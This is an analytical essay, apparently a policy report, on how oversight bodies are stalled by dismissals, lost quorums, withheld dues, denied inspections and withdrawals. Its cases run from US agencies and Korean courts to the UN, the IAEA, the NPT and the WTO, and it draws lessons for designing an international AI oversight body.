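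The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees on the evening of 7 December, a month before Democrats take control of the chamber. Confirming them would give the commission the four members it needs for a quorum, but its main decisions also need four votes in favour. The two Democrats and two Republicans would all have to agree, so any one of them could block an investigation. A body that reopens with exactly its quorum may still be unable to act.

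The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) checks whether American counter-terrorism programmes respect privacy. In January 2025 Trump removed its Democratic members, including Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, leaving one Republican. According to The Record, the board could no longer open or close projects, although staff could continue work already approved. A district judge reinstated LeBlanc and Felten in May, but an appeals court suspended that order in the summer. The effects reached beyond the United States, because an agreement on transferring Europeans' personal data to America relied substantially on the board's independent reports, as LeBlanc noted in an interview published by Just Security.

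The president went furthest with the Election Assistance Commission, a bipartisan body that helps states run elections. He removed all its members (Blacksberg 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*).

### Trump v. Slaughter

The dismissals broke statutes protecting members, and the administration argued that those statutes were unconstitutional. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed, six to three, in a case brought by Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC members from removal without cause.

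Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one elected president, so the president must be able to hold anyone who wields it accountable by threatening removal. The FTC issues binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues on the government's behalf, all of which the Court counted as executive power. The democratic argument has weight, because voters can punish a president for what a regulator does but have no way to punish a commissioner whom the president cannot dismiss.

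Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent defended agency independence on historical grounds, arguing that the Constitution has no clause on removing officials and that Congress created the first modern independent agency in 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). She also asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be exempt. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

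The Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of other bodies at will. The Court left open whether the president can also directly dismiss officials whom an agency's leaders appoint. The answer matters for any regulator whose staff are meant to carry on when its members are gone.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority. A supermajority would force the president's appointees to win over a member of the other party. A quorum would let the Senate stop an agency by refusing to confirm anyone. Both can restrain a president who wants the agency to act, but not one who wants it to do nothing. A high quorum helps the second kind of president, because fewer dismissals are needed to stop the agency from acting.

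### The danger of acting without a quorum

Members of a body that falls below quorum are tempted to carry on, as two members of the NLRB did. In December 2007 the board had four members and knew that two were about to leave. The four delegated the board's powers to a group of three, one of whom left days later. The statute allowed two members to act as the quorum of a three-member group, so the remaining two continued for 27 months and issued roughly 600 decisions, mostly in cases they thought uncontroversial.

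New Process Steel, one of the companies that lost before the two members, argued that two people could not act as the board. In June 2010 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *New Process Steel v. NLRB*, holding that a group to which the board delegates its powers must keep at least three members. The dissenters argued that Congress could hardly have preferred a board that did nothing. The ruling put the two members' decisions in doubt, including those that workers had already relied on.

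The board had the same problem again in 2014, when the Court held that President Barack Obama had unlawfully appointed three members during a short break in the Senate's business. The board had therefore lacked a valid quorum for about a year and a half. A body that acts below quorum may keep working, but anyone who dislikes a decision can challenge it years later without arguing about its merits.

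South Korea's Constitutional Court avoided the problem by acting before it lost its quorum. The law requires at least seven of its nine justices to hear a case. Three were to retire on 17 October 2024, and parliament, which selects three of the nine, had not chosen successors because the parties disagreed over how many each could name. Lee Jin-sook, the head of the broadcasting regulator, was suspended until the court ruled on her impeachment. She argued that the quorum rule would leave her suspended indefinitely without a trial. On 14 October all nine justices suspended the rule for vacancies caused by retirements.

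Two months later parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law, and the court took up the case with six justices. The constitution requires six votes to remove a president, so any one of them could have kept him in office. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint the three justices parliament had by then selected, and parliament impeached him as well. His replacement appointed two of them. In April 2025 eight justices removed Yoon unanimously.

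The result is hard to regret, but a court that suspends a law limiting its own power sets an uncomfortable precedent. A court packed with a government's allies could use the same reasoning to let a few of them decide every case. The Korean justices reduced this danger by acting unanimously, temporarily and while they still had a full bench. A charter could do better by stating in advance what happens to pending cases when seats are empty.

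### Counting only the filled seats

A body can keep working despite vacancies if its quorum is a majority of the members in office. A nine-seat body with six vacancies would then need two members for a quorum instead of five. Blocking appointments would stop the body only after a full six-year term, once every seat was empty.

The FTC's rules count its quorum this way. When Trump fired its two Democrats in March 2025, the commission kept working with only Republican members. The rule prevented paralysis but left the commission in the hands of the president's party.

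South Korea's broadcasting regulator shows how much a few remaining members can do. It has five seats, but its law required only the votes of a majority of the members in office. On 31 July 2024, Lee Jin-sook's first day as chair, only she and one colleague held seats, both chosen by the president. They appointed directors to the boards that oversee two public broadcasters, and parliament impeached her for it. In January 2025 the Constitutional Court split four to four over whether two commissioners could lawfully make decisions, so she kept her job.

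Drafters could limit the abuse by setting the quorum at a majority of the filled seats but never fewer than three members, who must not all come from the same region or party. With nine seats and six-year terms, a block on appointments would then take up to 4.7 years (7 × 6/9) to deprive the body of a quorum, instead of 3.3. A government that can dismiss members could still remove the quorum by leaving fewer than three in office.

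### A second meeting with a lower quorum

Companies have long had a way to keep shareholders from blocking decisions by staying away. Under many companies' articles, a shareholders' meeting that lacks a quorum adjourns, often for a week, and whoever attends the second meeting can act.

An oversight body could do the same, but the second meeting should deal only with the first one's agenda, after proper notice to every member. Otherwise a majority could call a meeting at an awkward time, let it fail for lack of a quorum and pass something controversial a week later. Small delegations would suffer most, since they often miss meetings because they lack staff or money for air fares. Remote voting would help them more than a high quorum does.

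The remedy does little about vacancies unless the remaining members can meet the second quorum. If the invented AI agency's panel needed seven of its nine experts at first and five a week later, staying away would let Estmark's expert delay it by only a week. But three more vacancies would leave the panel unable to meet either quorum.

### Leaving work to the staff

Delegation helps even when every seat is empty. FEC staff still publish campaign finance reports and query excessive contributions. The NLRB's regional offices have kept conducting elections because the board gave them that authority long ago. A federal appeals court upheld the arrangement in 2015, after the Supreme Court had expressly left its validity undecided when ruling against the two-member board.

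In October 2024, three months before the dismissals, the PCLOB's members adopted rules for operating below quorum. In April 2026 the board used them to issue a staff report supporting Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden dismissed the report as the work of the sole remaining member, a former Trump official. The board called it a professional staff report. It may well have been, but with no other members left to dissent, the board had little chance of convincing sceptics.

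Staff expertise is also easier to lose than a charter might suggest. The FEC's annual report for 2026 estimated that the agency lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures that year.

Delegation therefore works best for functions that need little discretion, such as routine inspections, collecting declarations and publishing data. The charter should delegate these functions in advance, since members who have lost their quorum cannot. Penalties and contested findings should probably wait until the body regains its quorum, but the charter can pause any time limits until then. Such a clause would have protected the hundred or so FEC cases that were about to expire.

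American election law also lets complainants act for themselves. If the FEC fails to deal with a complaint, the complainant can sue it. If the commission then ignores a ruling against it, the complainant can sue the alleged offender directly. This works even when the commission has no members, though it favours people who can afford lawyers.

### Removal only for cause

After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot protect the members of a new American AI regulator from removal if it writes rules or punishes companies. Other legal systems can. Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's six-year term early, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law. By then, a new authority had long since replaced him.

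Protection against removal does not keep a body working if it takes years to enforce, so it matters who holds the seat during the dispute. Wilcox won in the trial court in March 2025 but spent nearly all of the next year and a half out of office. Lisa Cook, the Federal Reserve governor whom Trump tried to fire that August over alleged mortgage fraud, stayed in office while the courts considered her case. The Supreme Court found that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center. A charter should keep a member in place until an independent tribunal has confirmed the grounds for removal. It should also state the protection expressly. The law creating the PCLOB did not, so the board's dismissed members had to persuade judges that Congress had implied it.

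The drawback is that a body may be stuck for months with a corrupt or incapable member. Suspension on full pay, by a vote of the other members, would deal with the worst cases if a substitute filled the seat. If the seat were left empty, a false accusation would have the same effect as a dismissal. The International Court of Justice is stricter still, and removes a judge only if all the other judges agree that he or she is no longer fit for office. This keeps governments out of the decision, but one loyal friend on the bench can block a justified removal.

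International bodies rarely let one state dismiss anybody, but a powerful state can assemble a majority to do it. In April 2002 the OPCW's members removed their first Director-General, José Bustani of Brazil, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States led the campaign against him, complaining of mismanagement. It paid more than a fifth of the organisation's budget, and many members feared it would stop paying if he stayed. Bustani said he had angered Washington by trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2003 an international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but his successor was already in office.

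## Money: when one payer can stop the work

No rule on voting or appointments would have replaced the American money that OPCW members feared losing when they removed José Bustani.

### Dues, gifts and late payment

Members of an international body owe assessed contributions by law, under an agreed scale, and may add voluntary contributions. The UN General Assembly resets its scale every three years, based mainly on national income. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), the UN's regular budget for 2026 was $3.45 billion, of which the United States owed 22 per cent, China 20 per cent and Japan 6.9 per cent.

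Donors often earmark voluntary money, restricting it to a particular activity. That does little harm when the activity is vaccinating children, but donors to an oversight body could fund only inspections of their rivals. They can also stop giving at any time without breaking a rule, as Estmark did in the invented AI agency.

Assessed dues are a legal debt, but nobody can seize a government's money if it fails to pay. UN members have 30 days to pay after receiving the bill, and only a minority do. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The Liquidity Crisis at the United Nations* (2024) points out that a late payer faces no penalty unless it falls very far behind. Some delay is routine, since the American fiscal year begins in October and the UN's in January. China pays in full but very late, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China*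 (2026). If a body spends its budget evenly and a member with a 20 per cent share pays on 31 December, the cash runs out in mid-October, even if everyone else paid in January.

The United States stopped paying its UN dues in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). In September 2026 it paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026) reported that an American official had said any payment would depend on continued UN reform. At the end of that month the United States still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. All members together owed the regular budget about $1.46 billion, so the United States accounted for roughly nine tenths of that debt. India's delegate complained of this to the Assembly's budget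 committee in October, according to PTI's *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

Washington has also been willing to pay for some peacekeeping missions but not others, which the blogger casquebleu calls an "à la carte approach" in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*. In effect, this turns assessed dues into voluntary contributions earmarked for particular missions.

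### Losing the vote

The main penalty for not paying UN dues is in Article 19 of the UN Charter. A state loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly decides that the state could not avoid falling behind.

The rule works on small states. Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines paid enough in early 2026 to get back below the limit on arrears, according to UN Press' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Venezuela had lost its vote by January, when it owed the regular budget $38 million. The United States owed the same budget $2.196 billion and could still vote.

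Article 19 measures arrears against a state's own dues, so a larger contributor can build up a larger debt before it loses its vote. A state that owes a share s of an annual budget B keeps its vote until its debt reaches 2·s·B. For a state with a 22 per cent share, that limit is 44 per cent of a year's budget. The September payment left the United States owing about two years' dues at current rates, which was just low enough to keep its vote. The penalty also applies only in the Assembly, so a permanent member that lost its vote there would keep its veto in the Security Council.

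The Assembly has been reluctant to enforce the rule against a great power. By 1964 the Soviet Union had passed the two-year mark because it refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Congo and the Middle East. Members avoided voting for almost the entire session so that they would not have to decide whether the Soviet vote counted. The United States, which had demanded enforcement, gave up in August 1965. UNESCO did apply its own version of the rule to the United States, which lost its vote there in 2013, two years after it stopped paying, and still did not pay.

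### Committees that no state can veto

Ten committees of independent experts monitor the UN's human rights treaties. The states that have joined a treaty elect its committee by majority vote in a secret ballot, usually for four-year terms, with half the seats up for election every two years. The experts review states' reports and rule on complaints from individuals. No government can veto a candidate or a committee's conclusions.

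But the UN's regular budget pays for the committees' staff, interpreters and travel. The 1965 treaty against racial discrimination made its member states pay for its committee directly, and in the 1980s the committee lost sessions because some of them didn't pay. To fix this, the General Assembly put the cost on the regular budget from 1994, which must have looked far safer. By April 2019 the chairs of the ten committees had heard that six committees would very likely lose sessions because states were paying their UN dues late, according to Scoop's *UN budget shortfalls seriously undermine work*.

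The large cuts came in 2025, when the committees lost about 28 weeks of meetings, or 30 per cent of their time, and postponed 39 reviews of states and 185 decisions on individual complaints. *UN financial crisis* (2026), a running record by the Geneva-based International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), tracks the losses of each committee. The table combines its entries with those from two other campaign groups' publications, Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026) and IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Beyond the UN’s walls*.

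| Committee | What it lost in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Committee against Torture | A whole session, for the first time, with six state reviews and 30 complaints |
| Human Rights Committee | Its autumn 2025 session, also a first; shorter sessions in 2026 |
| Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | Eight of the 20 working days in each 2025 session; shorter sessions again in 2026 |
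| Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women | Its summer 2026 session; shorter sessions otherwise |
| Committee on Enforced Disappearances | Two country visits delayed or cancelled in 2025; shorter sessions in 2026 |
| Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture | All but four visits in 2025, with 96 member states to cover |

The UN human rights office counted 30 weeks of cancelled sessions and 46 deferred reviews between July 2025 and March 2026, according to GICJ's *The UN Human Rights System Is Running Out of Money*. These counts overlap with the 2025 figures, so the two sets cannot be added together. By January 2026, 332 state reports were waiting for review.

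The committees have continued in reduced form, holding some meetings online. The UN Human Rights Committee "remained a standing body", as one expert said at the close of a session, though its next session had already been postponed. But the subcommittee on torture works by visiting prisons unannounced, which it cannot do online.

These cuts affected the committees even though nobody intended them to. The United States has never ratified the women's rights convention, so it cannot vote in that committee's elections and never has to appear before it. Yet its unpaid dues were part of the reason the committee's summer session was cancelled. Governments that dreaded a review had it postponed without having to ask.

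UN officials also had some choice about what to cut. In January 2026 the disability committee announced that it could not hold its March session because the UN's Geneva office had no money for sign-language interpreters and captions. The president of the Human Rights Council wrote to complain, and on 20 February the Secretary-General's office found the money. A charter could settle these choices in advance by listing the functions, such as inspections, that officials must cut last.

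### What withholding can achieve

There is a serious argument for the American position. The United States pays 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget but has one vote in 193, while members that together pay only a few per cent could form a two-thirds majority. Withholding money is one of the few ways a large payer can make the others take its views on spending seriously. Schaefer (2026) raised the subject with a committee of Congress in April, in *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*.

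American financial pressure has won concessions from the UN before. In 1985 Congress threatened to cut the American contribution unless large payers got more say over the budget, and the next year the General Assembly agreed to seek consensus on the budget's size. In 1999 Congress offered to pay off old arrears on conditions that included a smaller American share, and in 2000 the Assembly lowered the maximum share from 25 to 22 per cent. Since the latest crisis began, the UN has cut 3,116 posts from its regular budget, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

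A smaller budget doesn't make the UN safer from withheld dues, because 22 per cent of it would still be missing if the United States stopped paying again. Withholding also punishes the members that paid in full. A fairer bargain would give large payers more weight in setting the size of the budget, for instance by requiring approval from a majority of members that together pay a majority of the dues. In return, each payer would agree to be bound to pay its share of whatever budget the members adopt.

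### Refunding money that never arrived

One of the UN's rules made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to return unspent money to members, including those in arrears, as credits against their next bills. When a member did not pay, the UN could not spend that member's share, so the missing money counted as unspent and the UN had to credit members with money it had never received.

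Suppose the budget is 100, a member with a 22 per cent share never pays, and members are credited for unspent budget the following year. In the first year the body receives and spends 78. It then owes members 22 in credits, so it can bill them for only 78 the next year, and because the same member still doesn't pay, it receives about 61. In the third year it receives about 47, so one member's refusal to pay its 22 per cent share has cut spending by more than half. The UN's credits came more slowly, but they compounded in the same way.

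The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) that the 2025 shortfall alone would have obliged the UN to return $420 million of regular budget money in January 2027. The obligation came from a rule, about 75 years old, that made the UN return unspent money even if it had never received it. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns unspent money only if it has the cash, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). The old rule makes sense when every member pays, which is presumably why nobody had tested it against a large member that didn't.

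### How long a reserve lasts

If a member that owes a share s of an annual budget B stops paying, the body is short of s·B each year. A reserve R then lasts

R / (s·B) years

The table applies this to two invented bodies and two real ones. The UN's reserve is its Working Capital Fund. The IAEA figures are approximate.

| Body | Annual budget | Largest share | Reserve | Time it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
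| Invented body A | 100 million | 22% | 10 million | 5½ months |
| Invented body B | 100 million | 10% | 25 million | 2½ years |
| UN regular budget, 2026 | $3.45 billion | 22% | $250 million | 4 months |
| IAEA regular budget | €430 million | 25% | €15 million | 7 weeks |

The formula assumes that the other members pay steadily through the year. If they all pay in January, body A has 88 million to spend and lasts until mid-November. On that more generous assumption, the UN's fund should have kept it going into early November 2025. But UN Press reported that the UN had already borrowed all of the fund when officials briefed members in October, and was about to draw on another reserve. After that, it would have only the spare cash of some closed tribunals. In May 2026, officials expected the regular budget's cash to last until mid-August.

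To outlast a hostile government that withholds its dues for a four-year term, a body needs a reserve equal to four years of its largest payer's dues. That is 88 per cent of a year's budget if the largest payer owes 22 per cent of the budget, and 40 per cent if it owes 10 per cent. Members dislike leaving that much money idle, and they may be tempted to skip a payment because the reserve will cover it.

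### The WTO and the IAEA

WTO members pay according to their share of world trade, so the largest payer, the United States, owes only about 11 per cent of a budget of some 205 million Swiss francs. In March 2025 the United States told other members that it was holding back its dues for 2024 and 2025 while it reviewed its spending on international organisations. By then it was a year behind, so under WTO rules its delegates could not chair committees. That October it paid the 2024 dues, about $26 million. The WTO planned for payments to stop for longer but kept working through a painful cut, which would have been a crisis if the missing share had been 22 per cent.

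The United States did more harm at the WTO by objecting to the budget than by failing to pay. It objected to the 2020 budget in late 2019, weeks before the Appellate Body lost its quorum. Members settled by limiting the judges' fees to 100,000 francs for the year, about an eighth of the previous amount. They could have outvoted the United States, because the WTO agreement allows a two-thirds majority that includes more than half of all members to adopt the budget, but they preferred consensus, as they did with appointments.

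The IAEA looks more exposed. The United States owes about a quarter of the agency's regular budget and usually pays late in the year. In 1982, after the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, the United States suspended its participation and payments for several months, until it had assurances that Israel could take part. A reserve covering several weeks of spending would not have been much protection if the dispute had lasted. The agency has also relied on voluntary contributions for some of its most sensitive work. When the 2015 nuclear deal added inspections in Iran, which the agency estimated would cost €9.2 million a year, these contributions at first covered much of the work.

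Large payers can also restrain the IAEA without withholding money. From the mid-1980s until 2003 they insisted that its budget grow no faster than inflation, while the amount of nuclear material under inspection rose steeply. The limit was lawful and many members supported it, so it was not paralysis. But over eighteen years it probably limited inspections more than the 1982 boycott did.

### Caps, interest and budgets that renew themselves

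A ceiling on any one member's share of the budget addresses the cause of the problem. The UN adopted its ceiling to avoid relying too much on a single state, as ISHR notes. In 1985 the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, suggested lowering it to 10 per cent. Today that would cut the combined share of the United States and China from 42 to 20 per cent and raise the other members' share from 58 to 80 per cent. The others' bills would rise by 38 per cent on average. Poorer members would object, with good reason, to subsidising the two largest economies. Those two would also have less at stake in how the body spends its money, and perhaps less interest in it.

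Interest on late payments is easy to add. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, charges 3 per cent a year on overdue payments, rising later to 6 per cent. This encourages finance ministries that pay late out of habit to pay on time, but it won't persuade a government that has decided never to pay.

Multi-year budgets give members fewer chances to hold up approval, but they do not force anyone to pay. A body with a four-year budget can still run out of money if its largest member stops paying in the second year.

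Automatic continuation keeps a body funded when its members fail to adopt a budget. If the European Union starts a year without one, it can spend a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. In the United States, by contrast, much of the government closes when Congress passes no funding, as it did for 43 days in autumn 2025. However, continuation lets a member shrink the body by blocking every new budget, since at 3 per cent inflation a frozen budget loses about 14 per cent of its value in five years. Drafters can prevent this by linking the continued amount to inflation.

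### The official who asked for nothing

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders, has a source of money outside the annual budget. Under the 2010 law that created it, the Federal Reserve must transfer the amount the bureau's director considers reasonably necessary, up to a ceiling. Congress designed this funding to protect the bureau from hostile budget committees, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

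In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. He thought its existing balance was excessive and wanted most of its work to stop. That November government lawyers argued that the Federal Reserve could not lawfully fund the bureau because the Federal Reserve was making no profit. A federal judge rejected the argument at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million. By then Congress had also cut the ceiling on the bureau's funding by nearly half.

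The 2010 law protected the CFPB's money from legislators but let a single official, chosen by the president, refuse it. Under a better rule, the central bank would transfer a fixed amount, adjusted for inflation, on a fixed date, and only a vote of the body's members could send any of it back. The CFPB has one director and no members who could hold such a vote. Even under this rule, Congress could have lowered the amount, and only a constitution or a treaty could prevent that.

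### Living on fees

Some bodies hardly need their members' money. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) gets about 95 per cent of its income from fees, mostly for international patent applications, so no state could leave it without funds by withholding dues. If its members fail to adopt a budget, the previous one continues. The European Patent Office, which examines patents for 39 countries, also funds itself, keeping its examination fees and half of the annual fees that owners pay to keep European patents in force.

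The second source gives the European office a reason to grant patents, since a rejected application earns no annual fees. Its staff union has long complained that managers put output ahead of careful examination, which the office disputes.

The US Food and Drug Administration offers stronger evidence. Since 1992 drug companies have paid it fees, which now cover most of the cost of reviewing new medicines. In return, the agency works to deadlines that it renegotiates with the industry every five years. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The agency disputed their data. Reviews did become much faster, which also saves lives. Congress does not let the fees replace public funding altogether.

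Fees have advantages for an AI oversight body, but they would make it dependent on a few companies, whereas WIPO has tens of thousands of applicants. The companies that create the work would pay for it, and the body could refuse to clear the models of any company that didn't. It has no comparable hold over a government. But if five AI companies paid all the fees and the largest paid 35 per cent, body A would use up its reserve in under three and a half months after that company left.

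If the body charged for each training run it reviewed, it would lose income every time it stopped one, and a general pause in training would bankrupt it when it was needed most. An annual levy based on computing power or revenue would avoid this. A levy on profits would not work, since several leading developers have lost money for years. The European Union had this problem with its supervision fee for very large online platforms, which depends on their profits. Some loss-making platforms paid nothing, and Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act, but it left the fees in place while the Commission corrected this.

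Capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it oversees, can happen even if no company threatens to withhold payment. Staff may come to see the largest payers as customers, and may hope to work for them. Companies should therefore have no part in setting the levy or the budget, and none should pay more than a fixed share of the budget, say 10 per cent. Five companies under that cap could cover at most half of the budget, so governments would have to pay the rest.

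If four of the five companies were American, and the United States paid a further 10 per cent as a member, half of the body's income would depend on the US government, which could order the companies not to pay. The other members could respond by keeping the companies' models off their markets until the levy was paid, but this would work only if they were willing to go without the models themselves.

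## Refusing access, leaving, and carrying on without the blocking member

An oversight body can have fair voting rules, full panels and a large reserve, and still learn nothing about a state that keeps its inspectors out. The state can also leave if pressure on it grows, and the other members then have to work out how much they can do without it.

### Iran shuts the door

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA Board found Iran non-compliant, and on 22 June the United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. On 25 June Iran's parliament voted 221 to 0 to suspend cooperation with the agency. Under the law, which took effect on 2 July, inspectors need permission from the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, and the safety of nuclear sites and scientists must be guaranteed first. The agency pulled its inspectors out on 4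 July.

Some inspectors returned in late August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power reactor. In September the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void after UN sanctions returned and the Board passed a resolution that November. A new war broke out on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In the quarter before November 2026, the agency inspected only Bushehr, which the bombing had not damaged, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

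When the bombing began, Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, by the agency's estimate. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs, at about 42 kg each. Inspectors are supposed to check material like this every month. By November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months and could not say where it was, or whether Iran had enriched any of it further. They had also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

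Reopening the sites would not undo all of this. Inspectors count and seal material, then check on each visit what has changed since the last one. After a long gap they have to rebuild the history from the inspected state's own records, and they may never be sure that nothing is missing.

At the Board's November 2026 meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). In September Iran had called normal inspections under attack "materially impracticable" (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). Iran also told the agency that talks on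 monitoring could not proceed while the country faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

Iran's argument deserves some weight. Israel and the United States bombed sites that inspectors had been visiting for years, so Iran may reasonably fear that showing inspectors where its uranium is now would also reveal the location to future attackers. But Iran began cutting back inspections in 2021 and removed agency cameras in 2022, well before the war. It also remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it accepted inspections, and a state cannot cancel a treaty duty by passing a domestic law. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

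Any AI treaty with inspections would raise the same fear, because the inspectors' files would list the locations and power supplies of a country's most valuable data centres. Members could promise not to attack sites that another member has declared. India and Pakistan made such a promise about nuclear sites in 1988, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Such a promise gives no protection against a state that has not made it. Israel, for example, has never joined the NPT. In September 2025 Iran proposed that the IAEA's General Conference condemn attacks on nuclear sites, but withdrew the proposal after heavy American lobbying.

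### Making a refusal count

Under the NPT's standard inspection agreement, the Board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency is unable to verify that no nuclear material has gone missing. Inspectors do not have to prove that the state built a bomb, which would be hard without access to its facilities. If they did, refusing access would most benefit the states with the most to hide.

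An AI charter could go further and presume a breach if a state has refused access for, say, 30 days, leaving that state to disprove it. WTO panels can already take the milder step of drawing unfavourable conclusions when a government withholds evidence. But states also refuse access for honest reasons, such as protecting military secrets or, in Iran's case, fear of attack. A fair presumption would need to offer them an alternative, such as inspectors from a neutral country or the partial access that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The presumption would settle only whether there was a breach, and governments would still have to decide separately whether to act on it.

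### North Korea's two exits

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its inspection agreement until 1992. Within months, inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA demanded access to two sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

Article X of the NPT lets a state leave after three months' notice if it explains which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. On 11 June 1993, one day before its notice ran out, North Korea suspended its withdrawal during talks with the United States. It left the IAEA a year later, but its inspection agreement remained in force because North Korea still belonged to the NPT. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor programme, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

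The deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea broke the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled the inspectors, who left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, claiming it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other parties have never formally agreed whether it left lawfully. The Board reported the matter to the Security Council in February, but the Council adopted no resolution on it. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 under another deal, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. Since then the agency has followed the programme mainly by satellite.

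Some of this was a drafting failure, because the treaty did not say what happens when a state suspends its notice of withdrawal. A sentence restarting the notice period in that case would have removed North Korea's claim that it could leave overnight. But a longer notice period would not have kept the inspectors in, because North Korea had already expelled them. The notice period gave the other members time to respond, but they could not agree on how.

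### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

A powerful state can leave more openly. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered withdrawals from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement, and both took effect a year later. The United States is due to leave UNESCO for the third time on 31 December 2026. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies and treaties, including the UN's 1992 climate convention.

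The list did not include the IAEA, the WTO or the International Monetary Fund. The United States can block major decisions in the last two, which fits the view that powerful states stay where they have a veto. But the United States chose to leave the climate convention, where it could have blocked almost anything because the parties have never agreed on voting rules and decide by consensus. A veto protects a state from decisions it dislikes, but it gives the state no reason to stay in a body whose whole purpose it rejects.

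A state that leaves also gives up its power to obstruct. The American delegation quit talks on a pandemic agreement in January 2025, and that May the WHO's members approved the text in committee by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. They also raised their dues by a fifth, but still had to cut the next budget by about a fifth from the amount first planned. The United States left owing about $260 million. The agreement will not bind the United States, although many of the companies that would make vaccines in a pandemic are American.

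### An appeal court for those willing to use it

WTO members that wanted an appeal court, led by the European Union, created another one in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They based it on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which lets two governments settle a dispute by binding arbitration without anyone else's approval. Members had used Article 25 only once before.

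WTO Plurilaterals, a website that tracks agreements among groups of WTO members, describes how the arrangement works. When two participants have a dispute, they agree at the start to send any appeal to arbitration. Before the panel circulates its report to all WTO members, either side can have the proceedings suspended, so the report never reaches the point at which the loser could appeal to the empty Appellate Body. The appeal must follow within 20 days. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, then have 90 days to rule. Other WTO members may comment on the award, but they can't block it because it binds the two parties without a vote.

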